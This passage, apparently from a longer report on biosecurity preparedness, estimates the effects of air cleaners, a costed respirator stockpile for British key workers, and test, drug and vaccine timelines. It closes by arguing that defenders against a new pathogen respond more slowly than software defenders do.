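Each measure acts only on the transmission that the others have left, so their effects multiply. The first three percentages add up to 95, but together the measures cut transmission by only 68.5 percent, just enough to stop growth. At 0.95 infections per case, new cases would take about two months to halve. With the fourth measure, they would halve in little more than eight days. A government that aims to cut transmission by exactly two thirds will therefore wait a long time for the outbreak to end, and a small lapse would start it growing again. The real reduction would be smaller if the same people followed all the measures and others followed none.

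Air cleaners are among the easiest measures to introduce, because people in the room don't have to do anything. In a classroom of 150 cubic metres, ventilation and other processes might remove airborne particles at a rate equal to two full changes of air an hour. A £250 cleaner that filters 450 cubic metres an hour adds the equivalent of three more, which cuts the steady level of particles by 60 percent. The effect on the whole outbreak is smaller, because people also infect each other at home and at close range. The most common problem is that somebody turns the cleaner down because its noise makes the teacher hard to hear.

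Ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling can clean the air quietly, but they need careful installation, and better ventilation may require building work. Both should therefore be installed in the years before an attack.

### A respirator stock for Britain

A reusable respirator is a rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. Safety regulators generally assume that a well-fitting one removes at least 90 percent of the particles its wearer would otherwise breathe in. If only essential workers have them, an outbreak may hardly slow, but hospitals, power stations and food shops can stay open.

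Britain's statistics office counted 10.6 million people in key-worker jobs in 2019. Some can work from home or stop for a while, so assume that 7 million must keep meeting other people. The prices here are assumptions too:

| Item | Quantity | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Masks at £20, with 15% spare for sizes and breakages | 8.05 million | £161 million |
| Filter pairs at £6, three per worker | 21 million | £126 million |
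| Fitting and training at £15 | 7 million workers | £105 million |
| Storage at £5 million a year | 10 years | £50 million |
| **Total** | | **£442 million** |

That is £63 per worker, or a little over £6 a year. If the filters expire after five years, replacing them adds £126 million. The masks and filters alone cost £41 per worker. Disposable respirators at 50p each would cost £60 per worker for 120 shifts, even at only one a shift, and the country would have to store 840 million of them.

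Fitting the masks could take longer than buying them. If each fitting takes 20 minutes, 2,000 trained fitters working seven hours a day would need 167 working days, or about eight months. With a five-month warning, the government would need to train more fitters immediately and start with workers in hospitals, power and water. It should also hand out the masks as it fits them, so that workers already have them on the first day of an attack. Beards prevent a good seal, and some people find the masks hard to talk through, so employers need a few powered hoods and should run a full practice shift.

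### Tests, treatments and vaccines

Scientists can design a laboratory test within days of learning a pathogen's genetic sequence. German researchers did so for Covid-19 in January 2020. But the first test kits sent out by the CDC, the American health agency, were faulty, which delayed testing in the country by weeks. A second, independent design would cost little and guard against such a failure. Home tests took most of that year to arrive, so early in an outbreak, laboratories should save their capacity for hospital patients and essential workers.

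Existing drugs are the best hope for treatment in the first months after an attack. A large British trial that began in March 2020 had found by June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among Covid patients on ventilators by about a third. It produced results that fast because doctors across the country enrolled patients in one simple trial. Other countries could prepare the paperwork for such a trial now, but they can't know whether any existing drug will work.

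Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence became public. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of 100 days. If each case infects three people and each round of infection takes five days, 100 days allows 20 rounds, enough in principle for one case to become 3.5 billion. Delivering a vaccine on day 100 would be a great achievement, but people would still need the other measures to survive until then. Some countries stockpile vaccines against known threats such as smallpox, but they cannot stockpile one for a pathogen that nobody has seen.

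### Why attackers may keep the advantage longer than in software

An AI model that finds a software flaw can often write the fix, and a company can send that fix to a million computers overnight, but there is no equally fast way to protect people from a new pathogen. Moderna finished designing its Covid-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time, so an AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved only two days.

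Some of the delay in deploying a vaccine is hard to remove, because researchers have to wait to see whether vaccinated people fall ill or have side effects. Factories then have to make billions of doses, and nurses have to give them one person at a time. Meanwhile, a contagious disease keeps spreading without further effort from the attacker. AI may shorten many of these steps, but it would have to speed up trials, manufacturing and vaccination as well as vaccine design for defenders to respond as fast as they do in software.

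The attacker's advantage has limits. Someone who downloads a hacking model can try it the same evening, while a biological attacker has to obtain materials, and somebody may notice each purchase. A contagious weapon may also kill the attacker's own supporters, which should deter many groups, though not all. Respirators and air cleaners work even when nobody knows which pathogen is in the air, so they can be in place before an attack, which is the only way to avoid the wait for a vaccine.
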